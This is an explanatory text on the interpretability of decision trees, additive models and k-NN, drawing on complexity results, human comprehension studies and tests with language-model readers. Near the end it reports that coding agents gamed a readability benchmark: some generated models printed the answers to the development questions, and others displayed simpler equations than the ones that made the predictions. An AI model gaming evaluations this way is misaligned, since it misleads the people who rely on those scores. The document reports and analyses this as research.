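An algorithm takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input, such as the square. Four classes of problem matter here that probably have no such algorithm for their hardest members:

- NP contains questions where a program can quickly verify a proposed solution. An example is whether changing at most five features could change a prediction, because anyone can run the model on the proposed changes.
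- coNP contains questions where a program can quickly verify a counterexample. An example is whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains questions with one search inside another, such as whether there is a set of five features that no change to the other features can defeat.
- #P contains counting problems, such as how many of all possible applicants would get a loan.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nearly all researchers believe that P ≠ NP, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance of a problem that is hard for any of these classes.

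In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed that, for a given question, one family of models is more interpretable than another if the question falls into a lower complexity class for the first. They applied this ranking to trees, linear models and neural networks with yes-or-no features. The table adds later results for additive models and k-NN. "Nearest change" means the shortest distance for k-NN and the fewest changed features for the other models.

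| Model | Check a sufficient reason | Find a minimum sufficient reason | Find the nearest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Linear model | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Additive model with splines, or with few possible values per feature | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Additive model with boosted trees or neural networks, continuous features | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | NP-complete |
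| k-NN, Euclidean distance, fixed k | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| k-NN, sum of absolute differences, k = 1 | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| k-NN, sum of absolute differences, fixed k of 3 or more | coNP-complete | NP-hard | NP-complete |
| k-NN, yes-or-no features, fixed k of 3 or more | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

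The last two rows are identical, so by this measure k-NN with three neighbours and yes-or-no features is as hard to explain through its features as a neural network.

Neither trees nor linear models are easier to explain in every respect. Minimum sufficient reasons are easier to compute for linear models, but it is easier with trees to count how many of the inputs that share certain feature values get a positive prediction, a problem the table leaves out. A program can do this for a tree by adding up the counts for its leaves, whereas the problem is #P-complete for linear models because it amounts to counting the combinations of weights whose sum exceeds a threshold.

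### Redundant conditions in tree paths

A path in a tree is always a sufficient reason, but it may not be a minimal one. Izza and colleagues show this with a small textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a post. Its four paths are:

| Length | Thread | Author | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | not asked | not asked | skips |
| Short | New | not asked | reads |
| Short | Follow-up | Unknown | skips |
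| Short | Follow-up | Known | reads |

The path for a short follow-up by a known author has three conditions. The condition on the thread is redundant, because a short post by a known author gets the same prediction in a new thread. We can also see this from the two paths that end in "skips". The post conflicts with one only on length and with the other only on the author, so fixing those two features rules out both paths.

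In any decision tree, a set of features is a sufficient reason if every path to a different prediction conflicts with the case on at least one of them. Checking this is quick because a tree has only as many paths as leaves. Finding the smallest change that would alter the prediction is also quick, because a program can work out the change each of those paths requires and keep the smallest. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is harder because one feature may rule out several paths, and choosing the fewest features that rule them all out is a covering problem.

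Redundant conditions also appear in trees built to be as small as possible. One optimal sparse tree for noughts and crosses has a path with five conditions, but two of them, an X in the bottom right square and an X in the top right, are enough to determine the prediction. In the published optimal trees that Izza and colleagues examined, between 55% and 75% of the paths contained redundant features. They also trained trees of depth six or less with commercial software designed for interpretability. Redundant features appeared in 86% of the paths on a car dataset, 73% on a lending dataset, 17% on COMPAS and none on one dataset of handwritten digits.

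For some functions, every tree has this problem. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. A tree must test the signs one at a time, so the path for an applicant who has only the last sign tested contains ten conditions, although that sign alone is enough for a refusal. With m signs, this path is m times as long as it needs to be, whatever order the tree uses.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if the reason for calling them so is that their paths are short explanations. But their own results show that redundant features are easy to remove from a path. A program provisionally drops each feature in turn and searches the tree for a different prediction that has become reachable. If it finds one, it puts the feature back. This takes polynomial time, and the time was negligible in their experiments. *On Explaining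 Decision Trees* (2020) had already described a linear-time test for irrelevant conditions and a polynomial-time way to remove them. Removing features this way weakens one advantage of trees, because readers must rely on a second program instead of taking the explanation straight from the diagram, though that program's output is provably correct.

The repaired path may also not be the shortest explanation, because a shorter one could use features that the path never tests. For example, B's path in the income-first tree never tests late payments.

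### Additive models and the range of each curve

Minimum sufficient reasons are easy to find for an additive model because a given change to one feature moves the score by the same amount whatever the other features are. The lender's additive model refuses E with a score of −1. E's two late payments contribute −2, and the best possible contribution from late payments is +1, so changing that feature could raise the score by up to 3. E's income already contributes as much as it can, so changing it could not raise the score.

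The program fixes the features in order of these possible gains, largest first, and stops when the remaining features can't bring the score above zero. With the late payments fixed, E's score can't exceed −1, so the late payments alone are a minimum sufficient reason. The same ranking gives the smallest change, which is to remove the late payments, because E would then score 2. This shortcut doesn't work for a tree, because the effect of each feature depends on the answers to other questions.

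The only difficulty is to find the highest and lowest point of each shape function. Bassan and colleagues show that this depends on the values a feature can take:

- If a feature has a small fixed set of values, such as ten bins, the program can try them all. It doesn't matter what kind of model produced the curve.
- If a feature can be any whole number in a large range, trying every value takes too long. A number with 40 binary digits has about a trillion possible values.
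- If a feature is continuous, there are infinitely many values, and the program has to use the structure of the curve.

The extremes of a cubic spline are easy to compute. Each piece reaches its extremes either at its ends or where its slope is zero, and solving a quadratic equation gives the points where the slope is zero. The extremes can be much harder to compute for a neural network with a single input. Its curve may consist of straight pieces whose number doubles with each layer, so 100 small layers could produce about 10³⁰ pieces. A plot of the curve would usually give a good estimate of the extremes, but would not guarantee that the estimate is accurate.

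The result for boosted trees does not seem to apply to ordinary explainable boosting machines (EBMs). If each tree only compares one feature with fixed thresholds, that feature's curve has at most one more step than there are thresholds, and a program can list every step. Bassan and colleagues recommend binning continuous features, as EBMs do, to make explanations easy to compute.

They find that the possible input values affect the complexity of these questions this much only for additive models, not for trees, tree ensembles or neural networks. This seems to be because the difficulty of explaining an additive model can lie entirely in its one-feature functions, and it disappears when each feature has only a short list of possible values.

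Continuous features make it easier to tell whether a feature is redundant in the whole model, meaning that changing it never changes any prediction. Suppose the lender adds a feature that contributes either 0 or 0.2. None of the existing model's six possible scores lies between −0.2 and 0, so the new feature never affects a decision. Showing this requires checking every combination of the other features. There are only six here, but 20 features with ten bins each have 10²⁰, and the general problem is coNP-complete. With continuous curves, the other features can bring the score arbitrarily close to the threshold (as long as both decisions are possible), so any feature that changes the score at all will sometimes change the decision. For splines, a program can therefore just check whether the feature's curve is flat.

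Shapley values are easy for the score of a spline model but #P-complete for its yes-or-no decisions. For the score, they are the centred contributions we found for Q earlier. For the decision, we code a loan as 1 and a refusal as 0, and again fill in unknown features from the eight past records:

| Known about Q | Share who would get a loan |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.469 |
| Income | 0.75 |
| Late payments | 0.625 |
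| Both | 1 |

Learning Q's income raises the share by 0.28 if we learn it first and by 0.375 if we learn it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.33. The Shapley value for late payments is 0.20. The order matters because the threshold turns a sum into an all-or-nothing result. Even the baseline of 0.469 requires counting the combinations of features that lead to a loan, which is hard when there are many features.

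Rounding the model's numbers makes the count feasible when each feature has few possible values. Suppose a model has 20 features with ten bins each, and every contribution is a multiple of 0.01 between −5 and 5. The total can take only 20,001 values. A program can add one feature at a time and record how many combinations lead to each total, which takes about four million steps instead of 10²⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore suggest storing the model's numbers with less precision. The explanation would then be exact for the rounded model, which might classify applicants close to the threshold differently from the original.

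### Nearest neighbours and the choice of distance

Minimum sufficient reasons are NP-hard to find for k-NN under every standard distance that Barceló and colleagues consider. Their proof translates a well-known hard problem into k-NN. The problem is like placing cameras at as few of a town's junctions as possible so that every road has a camera on at least one end. The proof turns each junction into a feature and each road into a few stored cases, arranged so that a set of features is a sufficient reason for a certain prediction exactly when the matching junctions cover every road. A fast method for finding minimum sufficient reasons would therefore also solve the camera problem, and nobody knows a fast method for that.

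For k-nearest neighbours, the way to compute a counterfactual depends on the distance measure. Under Euclidean distance, the boundary between two stored cases is flat, so the inputs with a given prediction fill regions with flat sides, one for each set of cases that could win the vote. A program can use a standard optimisation method to find the point in each region closest to the original input, then keep the closest of these.

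For example, the lender's k-NN model with k = 3 refuses Q if one late payment counts as much in the distance as ten thousand of income. The closest input that would get the loan has an income of 42.4 and 0.98 late payments. There, F is exactly as close as C, and the model breaks the tie in favour of repayment. Nobody can have 0.98 late payments, so a useful explanation would have to keep that feature at a whole number. With one late payment, Q would need an income of 42.5.

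This method takes polynomial time only if k is fixed, and the number of regions to search grows very quickly with k. With 500 stored cases of each class, there are 500 regions for k = 1, about 62 million for k = 3 and 2.6 trillion for k = 5. Barceló and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in every case. The "polynomial" entry in the table therefore doesn't mean that the method is practical with 15 neighbours.

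If the distance is instead the sum of the absolute differences, finding the nearest counterfactual is NP-complete even for k = 1 with only one stored case in each class. Changing a feature helps only while its value lies between those of the two stored cases. If the value starts outside that range, the first part of the change adds distance from the original case without helping. The program therefore has to choose which features to change. Barceló and colleagues show that finding the counterfactual includes, as a special case, the NP-complete knapsack problem of choosing which items to pack under a weight limit.

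Checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason remains easy under this distance for k = 1. The program keeps the values of those features fixed, copies the other values from each stored case of the opposite class in turn, and tests whether the prediction changes. If it never does, the set is a sufficient reason. With three or more neighbours, this method no longer works and the check becomes coNP-complete.

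Hard problems of this kind can often be solved in practice. In one example, a one-neighbour model classifies black-and-white images as the digit 4 or 9. It labels a test image as a 4, and the closest counterfactual changes 13 of the 784 pixels to make it a 9. Those pixels mark differences between the digits' shapes that a reader would otherwise have to find by comparing whole images. There are about 6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 13 pixels, too many to try individually, but modern solvers can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. Barceló and colleagues used a laptop to compute explanations in under two minutes for one-neighbour models with hundreds of features and a thousand or more stored cases.

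### Hard to compute and hard to understand

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) describes an approach in which a model counts as interpretable if a program can compute its explanations efficiently, and uninterpretable otherwise. Barceló and colleagues (2020) are more cautious. They don't offer complexity as the right definition of interpretability, because most definitions refer to people. They also acknowledge that their ranking of models depends on the questions chosen and that worst-case results may not reflect difficulty in practice.

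The worst case matters little for small models. Finding a minimum sufficient reason in a tree is NP-complete, but a full tree of depth six tests at most 63 features, and each path is a sufficient reason with at most six features. A computer can quickly search for a shorter one, since it has to check at most about 7.7 million sets of features. Complexity classes describe how the work grows as models get larger, but the usual argument for trees assumes that they stay small.

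An explanation can also be easy to compute but too long to be much use to a reader. Suppose a linear model has 500 yes-or-no features and accepts anyone with at least 250 favourable ones. For an applicant with all 500, a program finds a minimum sufficient reason almost instantly, but that reason lists 250 features. A decision tree of depth five always has a sufficient reason with at most five features, even though finding the shortest one is formally harder. The theorems are about how long it takes to find an explanation, but a reader is likely to care more about how long the explanation is.

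Computational hardness limits what people can work out by inspection. If checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, we have no reason to expect a person to do it reliably for a large model when no known fast algorithm can. A loan officer who looks at three neighbours with 500 features each and names the two features that settled the case is probably guessing. Software faces the same limit, so a bank that promises every refused applicant the shortest possible reason may find that its solver doesn't finish in time and have to give a longer one.

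## What people and language models can do with each kind of explanation

To find out what readers get from an explanation, researchers can ask which models people prefer, test whether people can work out a model's predictions, or check whether people make better decisions with its help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) similarly distinguishes plausibility, which means that people find an explanation coherent and understandable, from utility, which means that it helps them reach their goal. Neither quality guarantees that the explanation is faithful.

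### Tables, trees and rules

A decision table lists combinations of conditions with a prediction for each. The lender's tree that splits income at 32.5 becomes:

| Income (thousands) | Late payments | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 32.5 or less | Any number | Default |
| Above 32.5 | 0 or 1 | Repaid |
| Above 32.5 | 2 or more | Default |

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with binary trees and two kinds of rules. Propositional rules use ordinary conditions like those in the tables. Oblique rules combine several features in one condition, such as "income minus five times the number of late payments is above 37.5". People answered questions more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables than with the other formats, and clearly favoured tables in a vote afterwards on which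 format was easiest to use.

The participants were business students who had never used any of the formats. They had to classify a case, check whether a statement was consistent with a model, and judge whether two models were equivalent. The last task may favour tables, because people can compare two tables with the same columns row by row. The lender's two trees make the same predictions but look different, because one starts with income and the other with late payments.

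*Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, adds that larger models in the same experiment led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers. Answering logical questions about a model was considerably harder than classifying a case. The advantage of tables may also depend on their size, since a table for ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 rows unless some can be merged.

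Piltaver and colleagues describe an earlier study in which students compared pairs of models and found trees more comprehensible than rules. The trees were all fairly simple, and larger ones got worse ratings in only some cases. Piltaver and colleagues suspect that students marked some trees down for contradicting what they already knew, in which case the ratings partly measured whether students agreed with the model.

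### Four tasks with a tree

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, then ran their own survey, with 98 questions. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves and sorted animals into seven classes, such as mammals and birds, by features like whether they have feathers or lay eggs. Of the 69 people who took part, 52 finished all the tasks: 26 students who had taken a data-mining course, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other IT specialists. Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers:

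| Task | What the person has to do | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the tree's prediction for an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Explain | Say which features would have to change, and which would have to stay the same, for the animal to get a certain other prediction | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about animals | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
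| Discover | Find the unusual property of a minority within a class, such as birds that can't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

The classify task tests simulatability for a single prediction, and almost everyone could do it. But people who can follow a path may not be able to answer other questions about the same tree. The explain task resembles B's problem after the lender's refusal, because B also has to read another branch to find out what would have to change.

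Experience made more difference in the harder tasks. Experts got 99% of the classify questions right. Students made mistakes about three times as often, but still rarely. In the explain task, experts scored 96% and students 83%. In the discover task, the scores were 89% and 64%. The two groups did equally well at validating statements. A bank that tested its explanations only on its own analysts could therefore overestimate what its customers would understand, especially if the customers wanted to know how to change the outcome.

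Using animals as the subject may have made some tasks easier. Piltaver and colleagues wanted a subject that everyone knew, so that unfamiliar terms wouldn't affect the results. But someone who reads that an animal produces milk can answer "mammal" without looking at the tree, so the 97.6% may include some answers based on what people already knew about animals. Prior knowledge would help less with a tree about lending, because few people could guess a lender's income cut-off.

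### What makes a tree hard to use

The most important influence was question depth, which Piltaver and colleagues define as the depth of the deepest leaf that someone has to reach to answer the question. In the lender's 32.5 tree, classifying B has a question depth of one and classifying Q has a question depth of two. The researchers compared questions of different depths while keeping the number of leaves and the number of branches per node fixed. In the classify task, greater depth significantly increased the answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons and the perceived difficulty in 16 of 18, but had no effect on accuracy. In the other tasks, accuracy tended to fall with depth, but not significantly.

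Part of the delay in the explain task came from clicking, because each answer needed as many clicks as the question depth. The classify task took one click at any depth, so its results are better evidence that long paths take longer to read.

People also took longer to answer when a tree had more leaves, but only if the question was not trivial. This is consistent with the distinction between a model's size and the work involved in one prediction. Someone who needs one short path can ignore the rest of a large tree, while someone looking for an unusual group of animals has to scan most of it.

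In the validate task, negated statements took longer, seemed harder and led to more mistakes than positive ones, and negation had a larger effect than depth, leaves or branching. A lender would probably do better to write "0 or 1 late payments" than "not more than one late payment", which means the same.

Piltaver and colleagues also asked for opinions. In one task, people compared two trees on a scale where 3 meant that one was much more comprehensible and 0 meant that there was no difference:

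| Comparison | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Drawn tree over the same tree in plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves over 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names over meaningless ones | 1.54 |
| Depth of 2 over depth of 4, both with 9 leaves | 0.15 |

People had almost no shared preference about depth once the number of leaves was fixed. When they rated 11 trees one at a time, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and 0.57 with depth. This supports limiting leaves instead of depth if the aim is a tree that looks simple as a whole. But when people needed a single prediction, the length of the path to it slowed them down most, and the ratings don't measure that. A tree with many leaves can still be quick to use if most cases reach a leaf near the top.

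The strong preference for drawings is harder to interpret. The tasks with right and wrong answers all used one drawing style, so we can't know from the survey whether people would have made more mistakes with plain text. The participants had also practised a lot with that style before they compared it with others, which may have biased them towards it, as the researchers acknowledge.

### The same tasks with sums and neighbours

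These experiments didn't test the graphs of an additive model or a list of neighbours. The results for trees don't carry over directly to these, because the same task can require quite different work with each kind of explanation.

Under the lender's additive model, B's score is −5. A higher income could add at most 4 and fewer late payments at most 3, so neither change alone would get B a loan. A person can work this out from the table of contributions with a little arithmetic. With the tree, a person can find what B would have to change without arithmetic, but has to look at a second branch. With a list of three neighbours, B would also need the other records and the distance measure to work out which changes would bring in different neighbours.

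We should expect people to find shallow trees easiest for classifying a new applicant, because a path stays short however many features there are, but it would take an experiment to measure how much easier. Because tasks differ so much in what they require, a single score for "interpretability" would depend on which tasks the experimenter included.

### Language models as readers

AI agents now carry out data analyses that people used to do themselves, so a fitted model may have a language model as its main reader. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, tested how well such readers understand different models. Each test had the same steps:

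1. Generate data from a known formula, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus some noise, often with irrelevant features.
2. Fit a model to the data and print it as text.
3. Give a language model the text and a question about the fitted model.
4. Mark the answer right or wrong, allowing a small numerical error.

In one example, the printed model was a linear equation, y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. The reader had to predict y when x₀ = 2 and the other features were zero, and the correct answer was 5.97. Other questions were about which features mattered, how a change would affect the prediction, or what input would produce a given output.

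There were 200 questions. The researchers used 43 to develop new models and kept the other 157 for the final evaluation. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the reader, the scores on the 157 questions were:

| Printed model | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.69 |
| Decision tree with eight leaves (a variant that smooths the predictions) | 0.66 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.49 |
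| TabPFN, a tabular foundation model | 0.17 |

The comparison included 16 existing models, but not k-NN. With 300 training cases and 20 features, a printout of a whole k-NN model would contain 6,000 feature values and 300 labels, and the reader would have to search them for each prediction. A list of neighbours for one case would be short but useless for most of the questions, which are about other inputs.

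The choice of data may have favoured linear regression somewhat. Many of the questions used data from linear formulas, which a linear model can reproduce almost exactly with a very short equation. Singh and colleagues also marked some answers against the formula that generated the data instead of against the fitted model. A reader could lose marks because the model had learned the formula badly, even if its printed text was easy to understand.

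Accuracy also depended on the type of question. Across all the models in the study, including several hundred new ones, readers named the most influential feature correctly in 88% of the final tests, but correctly predicted the effect of changing two features at once in only 27%. Oddly, predictions from data with two to four features were right 29% of the time, while those from data with seven to nine features, all non-zero, were right 90% of the time. Each type had only three tests, so the details of individual questions probably affected the results a lot.

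### Why the additive model scored lower

Although the explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model, it scored low, probably because its curves were printed as text. A person can see the shape of a curve at a glance, but a language model that gets only text has to read a long table of steps. Singh and colleagues note that the printouts of EBMs and some other accurate models get longer as the data grows.

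Another additive model in the study, SmartAdditive, scored 0.73. It prints a single coefficient for each feature whose curve is close to a straight line, and a table of steps for the others. It also smooths the curves so that it can print more of them as coefficients. Language models can evidently read a sum of contributions quite well if it is short enough. However, a printed coefficient only approximates the curve the model uses.

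The scores depended considerably on which language model read the text. Singh and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4 on the 43 development questions. With GPT-5.4, scores fell to about zero for the EBM and TabPFN and from 0.53 to 0.15 for a gradient-boosted tree model, but small decision trees scored higher. The researchers explain that GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text lacked the information needed, whereas GPT-4o answered anyway and was sometimes right by chance.

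Some of the EBM's 0.49 may therefore have come from lucky guesses. But an EBM's lookup tables contain everything needed to calculate its predictions, so any missing information must have been left out of the printout. In that case, the score is a fair assessment of the software's text output, but a poor basis for conclusions about additive models in general and a worse one for conclusions about people who look at graphs. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their tests measure interpretability for humans, and the participants in Piltaver and colleagues' survey strongly preferred drawings to text.

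### Readable text for a different model

Singh and colleagues used their tests to create new models. They had coding agents repeatedly rewrite a model's program to make it more accurate and easier for a language model to read. The agents produced 467 models in nine runs, and the best ones combined accuracy and readability better than any of the existing models.

Some of them achieved this by printing a simpler model than the one that made the predictions. HingeEBM, which scored 0.71, first fits a sum of bent lines, then adds an EBM to correct the remaining error if that error is large enough. It prints a linear equation that leaves out the correction.

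In one example, the data came from 2x₀ + 0.5x₁ plus a term for x₂ whose slope is 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below it. The model printed roughly:

y = 1.97x₀ + 0.52x₁ + 1.54x₂ − 0.12

For x₂ = −2, with the other features at zero, the true formula gives −0.6 and the printed equation gives −3.2. The hidden EBM captures the change in slope, so its prediction should be much closer to −0.6. A reader who calculated −3.2 would have followed the explanation correctly and still got the prediction wrong. The printed text also wrongly described the model as a ridge regression, a type of linear regression.

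The printed equation is a surrogate that comes with the model, and how closely it matches the model depends on the input. Inherently interpretable models are supposed to avoid this problem. The tests penalise a mismatch only when a question uses an input for which the equation and the model disagree by more than the permitted error.

Another of the new models, DualPathSparseSymbolic, blends black-box models to predict many cases at once but displays a short equation for a single case. Tests of accuracy usually use many cases, while the example questions about the printed text concern one or two. Such a model could therefore score well on both kinds of test without being accurate and readable at the same time.

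The simplest of the new models, a tree with four leaves, has no hidden part and also scored 0.71 for readability. But it predicted much less accurately than HingeEBM. On a scale where 0 is the best average rank across 65 datasets and 1 is the worst, the tree was at 0.59 and HingeEBM at 0.19. The readability score alone doesn't show the tree's lower accuracy or HingeEBM's hidden part.

The agents also found cruder ways to raise their scores, and some of their models printed answers to the development questions in the text. Singh and colleagues detected this because those models did much worse on the 157 new questions. A person who designs a model for human readers can make a similar mistake by tuning the explanation to the questions in a user study.

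### Do agents analyse data better with readable models?

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the new models help agents with complete analyses. They used BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and an analysis by human experts. Four agents answered the questions with standard tools, and again with a package of ten of the new models. GPT-4o compared the agents' analyses with the experts' and gave marks out of ten for correctness, completeness and clarity.

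| Agent | Standard tools | With the new models |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 | 7.9 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.1 | 8.7 |

The instructions drew the agents' attention to a package, but that alone can't account for most of their gains. When the researchers used the same wording for two existing packages, one of them InterpretML, which contains EBMs, the average marks of the two Copilot agents and Codex changed by less than 4%.

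The result suggests that agents work better when their models are easier to read, but the new package also differs from the old ones in other ways. HingeEBM prints a sign and a size for every feature, which helps an agent give a complete answer. In a dataset on mortgage lending, this revealed a small effect of gender, and the score for Copilot with Gemini rose from 4.6 to 8.6. A simplified equation may be enough for an agent that only needs the direction of an effect, but it could badly mislead one that has to explain a decision about a single applicant if the hidden correction is large for that applicant.

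The marking also leaves some doubt, because a language model judged the reports and clear, complete ones earned higher marks. A better test of the connection would change how a model is printed without changing its predictions, and count how often the agents reach the right conclusion.

### Simulating a model without using the explanation

A high score on a simulation test doesn't suggest that the explanation helped if the reader could have done equally well without it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in tests where a language model replaces the human participant. The language model, or simulator, had to predict the answers of a text classifier. One classifier decided whether film reviews were positive, and another identified people's occupations from short biographies.

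The simulator first received a description of the task and, in most versions, some examples of the classifier's predictions. Some versions added explanations in the form of LIME's estimates of each word's influence, reasons in ordinary language, or broader concepts that the classifier seemed to use. The simulator then predicted the classifier's labels for new texts, without any explanation of those texts.

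The classifier had labelled half of the new texts correctly and half incorrectly. A simulator that always gave the true label would therefore match it 50% of the time. But simulators that knew only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70% on several datasets. To reach 70%, they had to make at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes as well:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

The same texts often misled both the simulators and the classifier. Explanations slightly improved the scores of three of the four simulators but lowered those of the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

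In one comparison, a classifier had to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method linked the class "dentist" to words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave words such as "professor" and "faculty" as a concept that counted against that class. The explanations differed greatly in quality, but both methods scored 0.712 on average over the versions of the test that included concepts. The first list looks more informative, but it adds little for a simulator that already has information about what dentists do.

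Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves and made little use of information about how the classifier behaves. Explicitly instructing them to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Explanations made the clearest difference on a dataset of closely related emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did less well without help. The researchers acknowledge that these results don't prove the simulators made no use of the explanations.

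The lender's tree that splits income at 47.5 shows how easily a test can miss the difference. If the tree predicts default when the votes in a leaf are tied, it is right about seven of the eight past applicants and wrong about D. A reader who knew the true outcomes could match the tree's predictions for those seven without seeing the tree, so only D's case would show whether the reader had used it. For this reason, Poché and colleagues recommend including a large share of the model's mistakes.

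One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 0" and "Class 1", so that the simulator has to learn from the examples and explanations, but explanations can then score well merely by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues showed this by adding an explanation that linked each label to its class name, for example Class 0 to "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it beat every real method. In the lender's case, the equivalent would be telling the reader that Class 1 means "repaid", without mentioning income or late payments.

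These results come from text classifiers and from simulators that had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step. Larger models might follow the explanations more closely, or they might know even more about the task and need them less. The questions in Singh and colleagues' study are harder to answer from prior knowledge, because nobody can know from general experience how an invented feature called x₂ affects y, but the recited answers showed that other shortcuts are possible. Prior knowledge could help more in Piltaver and colleagues' survey, since people know a great deal about mammals and birds.

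### Preference, simulation and decisions

People sometimes prefer the explanations they perform best with. In the 2011 experiment, decision tables ranked first for both preference and performance, and in the survey about animals, the questions people rated as harder also took them longer. But people are not always good judges of what helps them. They may rate a tree as less comprehensible because it contradicts their knowledge, which is when they most need to examine it. The asthma term in the pneumonia model was valuable to doctors because it looked wrong. If the researchers had asked doctors to choose the most sensible of several equally accurate models, the doctors might have picked one in which the same pattern was harder to see.

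Simulation and good decisions can require opposite answers. In the 47.5 tree, D's path ends in default, although D repaid. A loan officer who answers "default" passes a simulation test, while one who looks at D's record, doubts the prediction and answers "repaid" fails the test but makes the better decision. Following the path correctly doesn't help anyone notice the mistake, because the path doesn't show that only two past applicants reached that leaf, with different outcomes.

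To measure how well people make decisions, an experimenter would have to mark their answers against the real outcomes and include cases that the model gets wrong. The experimenter would also have to compare people who see the explanation with people who see only the prediction and people who see neither. Even an explanation that is easy to read would add nothing to the decision if people who saw it did no better than people who saw only the prediction. The experiments with tables, trees and animals measured how well people read the model, so a lender can't use them to work out which format would lead its loan officers to make fewer mistakes.
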